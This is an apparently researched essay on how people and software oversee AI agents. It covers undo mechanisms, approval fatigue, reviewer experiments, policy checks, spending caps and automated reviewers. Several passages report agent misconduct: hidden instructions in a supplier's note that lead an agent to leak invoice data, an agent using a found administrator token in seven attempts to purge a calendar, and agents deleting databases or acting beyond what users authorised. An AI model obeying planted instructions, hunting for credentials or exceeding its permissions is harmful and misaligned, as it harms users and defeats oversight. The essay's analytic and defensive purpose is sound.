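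A transaction groups several steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. Suppose the shop's agent deletes the invoices and crashes before deleting the customer records. If both deletions belong to one transaction, the database restores the invoices automatically. But if the agent deletes both, the transaction makes the mistake final. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) therefore proposes making an agent's changes final only after the result passes certain checks, which protects against the mistakes those checks can detect.

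A database transaction cannot cover steps at several companies, so engineers use sagas, which date from 1987. A saga pairs steps with compensating actions. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a rental car, software cancels the hotel and then the flight. Cancelling may cost a fee, and some steps have no compensating action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that companies sort actions in advance into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and require explicit authorisation for the non-compensable ones. In SagaLLM, a 2025 system that *POLAR* describes, a language model writes the compensating actions, so they can contain mistakes too.

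### Results so far

The best evidence that undo helps agents comes from *STRATUS* (2025), a multi-agent system that repairs faults in cloud services. It treats each attempted repair as a transaction. The system saves a checkpoint, records its actions, and then measures how severe the fault is. If the repair has made things worse, an undo agent reverses the recorded actions, and the system tries another repair. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS had at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier agents. Undo may not explain the entire gain, because the comparison was between whole systems, but the developers consider it key to solving the complex problems. At Knight Capital, a similar undo mechanism might have reversed the attempted repair that made matters worse, but not the trades the router had already made.

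*AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context together with its working environment and keeps a record of earlier attempts. If it restored only the files, the agent would continue as if its deleted work still existed. Without the record, the agent might repeat the same mistake.

Undo features are rare in published research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. Ways to undo outside effects, such as payments, were rarer still. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that the evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, with only one study of agent applications in live use. Both reviews cover published work, so they may miss undo features that companies have built but nobody has written about.

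### Eight thousand actions in a million

Agents take so many actions that even a small share of irreversible ones can be a large number. Anthropic has estimated that about 0.8% of actions by agents using its models are irreversible. At that rate, a million actions would include about 8,000 irreversible ones. If these occur at random, a run of 100 actions has about a 55% chance of including at least one.

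Most of the 8,000 irreversible actions in every million will be intentional and harmless, like an email that reaches the right person. If one in 1,000 of them is a mistake, a million actions will include eight irreversible mistakes. The harm depends heavily on what those mistakes are, since all eight could be misdirected newsletters, or one could disclose a customer's medical history.

The share of irreversible actions also depends on the tools. When Railway added the grace period, the command that deleted PocketOS's database became reversible, even though the agent and its model stayed the same. A company can reduce its own share in the same way, then put its strictest protections on the irreversible actions that remain.

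### When a reversible error still does harm

Speed would matter even if every action were reversible, because other people may rely on an error before anyone corrects it. In the earlier example, the shop's agent misread a wholesale price of $80 as $8, which led to a retail price of $12. Correcting the price takes a second, but if 300 customers have already ordered, the shop must either cancel their orders or lose $68 on each, $20,400 in all. At 100 orders an hour, each further hour adds $6,800 to that loss, so the harm is again a rate multiplied by the response time.

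PocketOS had this problem while running on its three-month-old backup. Some of its newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix. Recovering the full database presumably helped, but someone still had to merge it with the bookings people had entered since Friday.

Such errors are harder to undo when several agents work at once. If one agent enters a wrong address and another ships a parcel there, correcting the address doesn't bring the parcel back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* notes that reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with what the others have done.

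An undo is also useless if nobody notices the error. Suppose an agent updates 5,000 customer records a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. After 120 days it has made 600 mistakes, none of them dramatic. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to its *Backups*. The oldest remaining copy would date from day 31 at the earliest and contain about 155 of the mistakes. Restoring it would remove the other 445, along with nearly 445,000 correct updates.

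The shop would do better with a log that records the old value before every change, so that staff can reverse individual updates. The log has to be in place before an error occurs. In *Recover deleted rows from SQLite on Railway Volume*, a forum user described ordinary software that had deleted entries from a credit ledger instead of anonymizing them. The user's team fixed the software, but when they tried to rebuild the entries from other records, they recovered only one.

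Nobody knows how common such errors are among agents, because people report only the incidents they notice. Regular checks can find some of them. If an employee compares 100 randomly chosen updates with the original documents every week and recognises any mistake she sees, she has about a 55% chance of finding at least one within eight weeks. A monthly backup from before the first mistake should still exist at that point.

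## What human approval can and cannot catch

The argument's fourth premise is that people cannot catch agents' errors by reviewing actions in advance, at the volume agents produce. This matters most for actions that nobody can undo, because refusing them beforehand is often the only correction possible. Agents may make too many requests for people to read, and people may miss too many of the errors in the requests they do read. Simple arithmetic is enough to settle much of the first point, and several teams ran experiments on the second in 2026.

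### Approving, watching and auditing

A person who approves each action can prevent any harm she recognises, but her work grows with the number of actions, and she usually sees only one step at a time. If she instead watches and interrupts only when necessary, she can follow more work, but she has to spot errors herself. If she audits finished work, she can choose a sample and review whole runs at her own pace, but too late to prevent any harm they caused.

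Most people combine these methods. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. The developers did some of their oversight before a run, by setting limits and planning with the agent. They wanted oversight to be efficient rather than perfect, and took shortcuts such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That shortcut is only as reliable as the tests, as the fruit-fly analysis showed.

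*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

### Fifty agents and ten reviewers

The number of people needed to approve every request is:

*reviewers = agents × requests per minute × minutes per review*

Suppose the online shop's 50 email agents each make two requests a minute, and a review takes 30 seconds. The shop needs 50 reviewers to keep up, one for each agent. If it has only ten, they review 20 of the 100 requests that arrive each minute, and the backlog grows by 80 a minute. After an hour, 4,800 requests are waiting. The ten reviewers would need four hours to clear them, even if the agents made no new requests.

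The backlog grows like this only if agents can start other work while they wait. If every agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue never exceeds 50 requests, but the agents work at about a fifth of their intended speed. The shop then loses most of what it hoped to gain from them, so it has a strong reason to hurry its reviewers. Ten people could keep up if they spent six seconds on each request.

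People already work almost that fast. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a simulated assistant, and those who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), the median decision took 16 seconds when people saw only a short description of the action, and 33 to 39 seconds when they also saw what the agent had done before. Thirty seconds per decision is therefore realistic for someone who reads the background.

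The shop could instead send people fewer requests, but then it matters which ones it sends. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An agent's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much of its work people need to review.

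### Why attention fades

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes why it is hard for people to watch over automated industrial plants. She argued that designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks the designers couldn't automate. The operator has to watch a process that rarely goes wrong and take over when it does. After about half an hour, even a motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Operators also lose their skills through lack of practice, yet they need more skill than before because they take over only when something unusual is happening.

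Later researchers named parts of this problem. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People also tend to lose situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in a system and what it means, when they go from doing a job to watching a system do it. A participant in a study of a web-browsing agent said that if he missed the moment to check its work, "it's hard for me to go back".

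Agents also cause approval fatigue because they ask for permission so often. By default, Claude Code used to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that after many such requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cites an earlier figure of 93%. In its survey, 47.7% of respondents believed they read such requests carefully.

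A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Measuring fatigue requires knowing how people respond to the dangerous commands.

In Anthropic's test of human approval, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to the software vendor Hyrax. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison because it used the results to justify making that reviewer the default. A different choice of commands could also have changed both percentages. The decline within a session is better evidence of fatigue, provided the later commands were no harder to judge.

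### What people catch in experiments

Even an alert reviewer can miss an error that doesn't show in the approval request. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong. To see a reason to refuse, the reviewer has to know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

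They tested 80 unpaid volunteers on cases like this, along with simpler ones. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. With a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log lowered it to 33%. The fourth screen showed the same facts as the log but joined them into one statement of what the action would do. People using it approved 24% of the unsafe requests.

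The last improvement is uncertain, because a difference that size between two groups of 20 could be due to chance. The information seems to have helped more than its arrangement. The information also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, 14% with the fourth screen compared with 8% with the short description. When an unsafe request depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 out of 30 whether they saw the log or the combined statement.

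In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check finished work by asking 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and passed those tests but contained a silent defect in two, such as ignoring refunds in a billing task. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

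Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They did more than the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, including most of those where they didn't fix the defect, but in 23 of the 65 they only did something general, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. A participant could expose the billing defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases, but in five of these they didn't recognise what it meant.

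Participants were usually confident even when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of those 43 cases. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they found the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. A company that wants careful review therefore has to give skilled people time for it, which makes the capacity problem worse.

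In Yan's experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Of the 34 people who had to approve or block each action, most let the assistant call the airport but stopped it from reading private messages or posting publicly about the trip. They blocked 60% of the seven actions overall. This figure may understate their judgement, because some may have been happy to accept an extra they hadn't requested, such as $12 travel insurance.

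| Experiment | Who reviewed | Share of items with a hidden or unrequested problem | Share stopped or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined statement | 20 volunteers | 50% | 76% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people outside software | 39% | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 36 people with Python skills | 33% | 39% |

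Problems were far more common in these experiments than in ordinary use, which probably made people more alert. Dissanayake and colleagues found signs of this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between, though that group had only six people.

When errors are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber the errors caught. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe and reviewers do as well as those with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Out of 100,000 requests, they would stop 76 of the 100 unsafe ones and refuse about 14,000 legitimate ones. Few companies would tolerate that for long, so their reviewers would learn to approve more readily and would miss more unsafe requests.

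Better displays do not necessarily make human review more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants working with the agent got the savings from an aquarium's annual pass wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The researchers then designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Many who accepted wrong answers said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

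*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced who introduced, caught and fixed errors in three real experiments. The human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors. These shares come from records of corrections, so they leave out errors that nobody noticed. The agents also caught some of the human's mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

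### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies design agents makes people worse at overseeing them. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". This goes further than the claim that people miss errors.

One argument starts with the user, who has to pursue her own goal while also judging the agent's plan, tools and results. The agent produces more text than she can read, so she begins to approve its requests out of habit. Because she does less of the work herself, she loses track of the details and gradually loses the skills to spot a mistake. As her oversight gets worse, the agent does still more of the work unchecked.

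Approvals may also create a feedback loop. Developers often train models on user signals, including approvals. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers treat that approval as a sign of good work in training, later models will produce more such summaries, and users will find it even easier to approve without thinking.

The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Decades of automation research have documented complacency and loss of situation awareness, and interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues document shortcuts among people who supervise agents. Anthropic's test suggests that attention falls within a single session. The evidence for lasting damage comes largely from studies of people using AI for other tasks, such as an early study of brain activity during essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues apply this evidence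 to people who supervise agents, but they call the feedback loop "potential."

To show lasting damage, researchers would have to spend months following people who supervise agents and measure whether they catch fewer errors over time. The existing evidence is mixed. In a single comparison among 36 people, Dissanayake and colleagues found that those who often used agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects than those who rarely did. Participants also fixed more silent defects after seeing their results from the first three tasks (51%, up from 28%), though practice may explain part of the improvement. In ordinary work, people rarely get such feedback on the errors they missed.

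Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. This is a good reason to think adapting will be harder, though it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

Their remedies include having reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, rotating people between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. They admit that users may dislike the extra effort and that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

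### Four conditions for stepping in

Passi and Singh attribute many of these failures to people lacking what they need to supervise. In their account, effective oversight requires adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Timely intervention depends on the other three.

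In one case from the biology laboratory, an agent had to label each moment in a video of a walking fly according to whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, could check the analysis quickly by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move in alternation. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. The plot was simple to inspect, but the check worked only because he knew how flies walk.

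The same check could also miss an indexing error. Python counts items from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs and the plot looks plausible, but each label is on the wrong frame. Ryo could have stopped the agent at any time, but he would not have seen from the plot that he needed to.

Passi and Singh find that companies tend to give users ways to intervene, and sometimes to control the agent, but do less to help them understand or observe it. A confirmation button is easier to build than a useful account of what an agent has done. Users may then take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. Knight Capital had the same gap, since staff could change the router's software but couldn't tell what the router was doing.

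The scientists in the fieldwork had far more time and expertise than most users, and they examined the agents' work closely after each run. The fieldwork shows how supervision can fail, but not how often. It also suggests that more reliable agents may be harder to supervise, because people become complacent when they rarely see failures.

### How people supervise Claude

The largest dataset on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. These calls cover many kinds of work, but Anthropic could not link them into complete runs. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, though almost all of them involved programming.

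In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Most users could therefore check the work every minute or so, while a few left Claude alone for most of an hour.

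People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

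Among the customers' agents, 80% of tool calls seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. A human seemed to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. The estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible comes from the same sample.

Claude made these classifications. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data by hand, but they checked the method on internal data. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound. However, customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. "Involved in some way" also covers much more than approving an action, so the figure doesn't show that people read 73% of the tool calls.

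Anthropic was also studying its own product. It concluded that rules requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. That may be right, but Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in that conclusion. In August 2026 it made automated review the default on several Claude Code plans, so the figures on manual approval describe an earlier version of the product.

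### Abandoned review or better aim?

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop checking every action and intervene when it matters. But they may instead have largely stopped reviewing, and interrupt only when something obviously goes wrong.

Some evidence supports Anthropic's reading. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual requests in Anthropic's data. People seem to put their effort into the decision that shapes the rest of the run. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who runs three or four coding sessions at once without approving each action. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks every review himself. This is sensible supervision, though the example comes from a customer story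 that Anthropic chose to publish.

The increase in interruptions could have happened even if people were stopping fewer bad actions in total. A new user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, and so has little need to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned approvals off can stop one only by interrupting.

Many interruptions are also unrelated to errors. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of their turns.

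The comparison also involves different people. Anthropic looked only at users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted Claude more from the start, and may also have had less attention to spare. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026.

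A better test would plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions, mixed with trivial mistakes, in the normal work of new and experienced users. If experienced users have learned to focus on risky actions, they should miss more of the trivial mistakes than new users do but catch at least as many of the dangerous actions, whereas if they have stopped reviewing, they should miss more of both. Anthropic could also check in its existing data whether experienced users mostly interrupt just before consequential actions or after the damage is done.

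For now, both readings probably describe some users. Neither supports relying on people to approve every action, since skilled users stop doing so in both cases, either because it is a poor use of their time or because they have grown careless.

### Few, consequential and legible decisions

Approval has the best chance of working when people face few decisions, each one matters, and the request makes its consequences clear.

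Requiring fewer approvals helps most with capacity. Suppose the shop's agents make 100 requests a minute, 0.8% of them are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, and only those need approval. A single reviewer would then receive 48 requests an hour and could spend 75 seconds on each. But she would pass 50 requests soon after the first hour, and Anthropic's testers were stopping only about 5% of dangerous commands by their 50th request. To keep each reviewer below 50 a day, the shop would need to divide the 384 requests from an eight-hour day among eight people, or be stricter about which decisions need approval.

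People find it hard to decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan asked 35 participants to set rules for whether an assistant could spend money, send or publish information, delete things and read private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed those decisions. When the assistant later asked about the seven actions that went beyond its task, these participants approved 67% of the requests, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action from the start. Yan added some participants to the group that set rules after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison, but asking people less often did not make them more careful.

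An approval request also has to show what the action will do. A person who approves "run the clean-up script" is guessing unless the request states how many files the script will affect, where they are and whether they are backed up. Software outside the agent should supply these facts, because an agent that has misunderstood a folder will also describe it wrongly. In Hossain and colleagues' design, a separate program records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's account.

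For the online shop, decisions suited to human approval might include permanently deleting customer records, emailing all 20,000 customers or changing a price by more than 30%. If these come up 12 times a day, an employee could spend five minutes on each and finish in an hour. At 100 requests a minute, the agents would make 48,000 requests in an eight-hour day, so software would have to allow or block the other 47,988 without her.

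## Limits and checks enforced by software

Software can approve or refuse tens of thousands of requests a day, but only if the requests pass through it before they take effect. In most systems they already do, because the harness and other programs carry out the actions the model requests. A company can enforce a limit in any of those programs, much as a bank enforces a card's spending limit without watching the cardholder.

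### One payment, from request to effect

Suppose the online shop uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A supplier sends an invoice for $1,450.00, but the agent overlooks the decimal point and requests a payment of $145,000. (The shop's payment rules are invented too.)

The payment software must first identify the agent making the request. If the agent uses an employee's login, every log will record the employee as the payer. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe an alternative that their company, Aurite AI, has built. The platform that runs the agent checks facts the agent cannot choose, such as where it is running, and issues a digital credential that expires within minutes. The payment software takes the agent's identity from that credential and ignores any name in the agent's message.

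The credential should also be scoped so that it works only for what the task requires. PocketOS's agent could not have deleted the database with a token scoped to managing web addresses. A token that lasted only minutes would probably have expired before the agent found it.

Choosing the scope of an agent's access is easy if the agent only pays invoices, but harder if it does many kinds of work. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. Their question appears in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST.

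The request then reaches a policy check, a program that compares it with the shop's rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". The shop allows payments of up to $5,000 to a known supplier if the amount matches an order. If the amount matches but is between $5,000 and $20,000, or the supplier's account number has recently changed, the software asks an employee. It denies everything else, including the $145,000 payment. If the agent had misread $1,450 as $4,150, only the rule that the amount must match an order would have caught the error, so the check's usefulness depends on the rules someone has written.

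These rules depend on the details of each payment. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a network rule can let an agent reach the payment service but cannot determine which payments it may make. Their system also refuses any kind of action that no rule covers, and records the refusal so that staff can add a rule. It keeps one record per kind of action instead of one per attempt, because an agent stuck in a loop could otherwise fill the log with retries.

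The shop can also run the payment agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can reach the invoices and the payment service but not the customer database or the open internet. Claude Code has an optional sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses its commands can reach, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). A sandbox that allowed changes only to the test copy would have saved the developer's 48,218 files, provided it checked where the folder pointers led.

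Caps on how fast an agent can act and how much it can spend limit the damage from errors that pass every other check. Suppose the shop's agent can spend at most $30,000 a day. If it starts paying genuine invoices twice and nobody notices until the next morning, no more than $30,000 will have left the account. A cap works only if it is connected to the system it is meant to limit, and Knight Capital's $2 million limit was not connected.

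A cap on how fast an agent can act lowers the rate in the earlier formula, where harm is a rate multiplied by a response time. If software had limited the file-deleting agent to 100 deletions a minute, the developer would have lost about 130 files in a response time of 80 seconds, instead of 37,500. But the agent would then have needed 73 minutes to delete the 7,300 files it was supposed to delete.

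Software also records the request, the decision and the result in a log that the agent cannot alter. In the system Oswal and Cadeddu describe, each entry contains a code computed from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one. A separate service signs the entries, and customers can verify the log with their own copy of a checking program. An operator who controlled both the log and the signing service could still rewrite the whole log. Customers with an older copy of the log could detect this but not prevent it.

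Each measure mainly addresses one premise of the argument against relying on human correction:

| Measure | Premise | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Spread | Staff can find one faulty agent and withdraw its access |
| Scoped, expiring credentials | Permanence | The agent cannot use tools that do lasting damage |
| Policy check | Volume of review | Software decides routine requests before they take effect |
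| Isolation | Spread | An error in one system cannot reach the others |
| Caps | Speed | Less harm happens while people respond |
| Log | Permanence | Staff can see what they need to reverse |

Most papers on such systems describe designs without measuring how well they work. Oswal and Cadeddu report no outcomes from their private trials, and Cruz gives no error rates. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a small test with four coding agents. Its gate, a program that blocked forbidden requests, intervened in 5 of 90 steps. In one of those steps, an agent tried seven times to purge a calendar, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate blocked every attempt. Without a gate, and with neutral instructions, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs.

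Companies also have to test whether a limit works, because a broken limit can look like one that has had nothing to block. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that the program checking their log once verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready.

### Fixed rules and automated reviewers

The shop's payment rules are fixed, so the same request always gets the same answer, and staff can read the rule to see why. Fixed rules suit payments because a program can compare the amount, the recipient and the invoice number as separate items.

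Other actions are harder to judge by rule. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out temporary files. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes only files the computer can recreate, and in another it removes the program's source code and history. A rule based only on the command has to allow it in both projects or block it in both.

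An automated reviewer, usually another AI model, judges each action in its context. Claude Code combines such a reviewer with fixed rules. According to Anthropic, the rules let the agent read files and edit those in its project, where users can review and undo the changes. Most other actions, including commands, go to the reviewer. A fast check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then reconsiders what was flagged. For example, if a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development) and Claude tries to delete them from the shared server, the reviewer should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

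In Anthropic's own tests, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to take a dangerous action the user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that staff examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

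The reviewer did better in Anthropic's later comparison with human testers, where it missed 11% of the planted commands. Those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the 52 cases were closer to reasonable problem-solving taken too far. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* puts the reviewer's miss rate at 81% in an outside test of 128 ambiguous system-administration tasks. Many of the risky changes in that test never reached the reviewer, because the agent made them by editing project files, which the fixed rules allowed. A company can therefore learn little from a published miss rate unless its own agents make similar mistakes.

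Wu and colleagues compared several kinds of check on 682 programming tasks in which an agent could easily do harm. With no check, the agent did harm in 19.7% of tasks. Five systems that judged actions from text, including one based on fixed rules, lowered this only to between 14.8% and 18.8%. The rate was lowest with Claude Code's reviewer, but the team ran it with an OpenAI model, so the result is better evidence about the reviewer's design than about Anthropic's product.

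The team's own system, Caper, first runs each command in a copy of the agent's working environment with the network switched off. It gives the reviewer a short report of what changed, then keeps or discards the changes. Caper cut the share of harmful tasks to 6.7%. In a second test, each of 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and command. The reviewer blocked the command in 62% of the harmless twins without the report but only 1% with it, and also let less harm through when given the report. Caper took about three seconds to approve a typical command, roughly as long as the reviewer took without the report.

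These results come from Caper's developers and apply to commands whose effects stay on one machine. Software can test a deletion on a copy of a folder, but testing a payment by making it would send the money. For payments, emails and other actions with effects outside the company, fixed limits on amounts and recipients matter more.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

False alarms are a problem for automated reviewers as well as for people, because most of the actions that even an accurate reviewer blocks will be harmless if harmful ones are rare. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a reviewer misses 10% of the harmful actions and blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 900 harmful actions but also blocks 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one in 12 of its blocks is correct.

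Anthropic's two-step reviewer shows how much depends on the rate of wrong blocks. The table applies its measured error rates to the same million actions:

| Reviewer | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions stopped | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 10%, wrongly blocks 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's fast check alone: misses 6.6%, wrongly blocks 8.5% | 66 | 84,915 | 1 in 92 |
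| Anthropic's two checks together: misses 17%, wrongly blocks 0.4% | 170 | 3,996 | 1 in 6 |

When Anthropic added the slower check, it accepted missing about 100 more harmful actions to avoid about 81,000 wrong blocks. That tradeoff is sensible for an agent that edits code on a laptop, where users can reverse most mistakes. A company whose agents move money might prefer the fast check alone or a fixed rule.

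The share of blocks that are correct also depends on how common harmful actions are, which companies rarely know. If only 100 of the million actions were harmful, about one in 112 of the first reviewer's blocks in the table would be correct. A team that looked only at the blocks might conclude that the reviewer was useless, even though it would still be stopping 90% of the harmful actions.

The harm from wrongly blocking an action depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, the agent is told why the action was blocked and looks for another way to do the task. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic says a wrong block therefore usually leads to one extra attempt.

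Suppose instead that an employee had to spend 30 seconds checking each block. The first reviewer's 10,890 blocks would take her about 91 hours, while all million actions would take more than 8,300. About one in twelve of the requests she checked would be harmful, rather than one in a thousand, which would give her more reason to pay attention. But she would not see the 100 harmful actions that the first reviewer had allowed.

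### Permitted payments that add up

Software that checks each action separately can approve a series of actions whose total nobody authorised. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give the example of a $4,800 transfer, which looks normal by itself. Five such transfers in a row to the same destination may be an attempt to stay below the amount a bank has to report.

The same series can come from an ordinary mistake. Suppose the shop's agent pays a $4,800 invoice but the bank's confirmation gets lost. The agent assumes the payment failed and sends it again, making five payments in all. Every request names a known supplier, matches an order and is below $5,000, so the policy check allows all five and the shop pays $24,000.

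A check that keeps track of earlier payments can prevent this. The shop could allow only one payment per invoice number and limit how much each supplier receives in a day. The overall cap of $30,000 would help even if nobody had thought of repeated payments, because it limits the total regardless of the pattern.

Marín and Chaudhary propose a more general method, which allows an action x only if:

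*S(x) ≥ B(x) + ε*

Here S(x) is an estimate of how well the agent will act, based on evidence about its behaviour. B(x) is an estimate of the risk that no single action reveals, and ε is a safety margin. B(x) has three parts: how far the agent's recent behaviour has drifted from its usual pattern, whether the system treats groups of people unequally, and whether the latest actions form a suspicious sequence. The estimates come from the agent's history, so the same $4,800 transfer could pass the first time and fail the fifth.

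Marín and Chaudhary have built the software but not yet measured its performance. They conjecture that the three parts cover every important failure. Running totals are much simpler and are enough for harm that a program can count, such as money spent or records deleted. They would not help with the invoice data in report.csv, where the harm depended on what an earlier step had put in a file with an innocuous name. Preventing that requires software that tracks where data came from, which Booth and colleagues list among the areas they want to explore.

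### Shared blind spots

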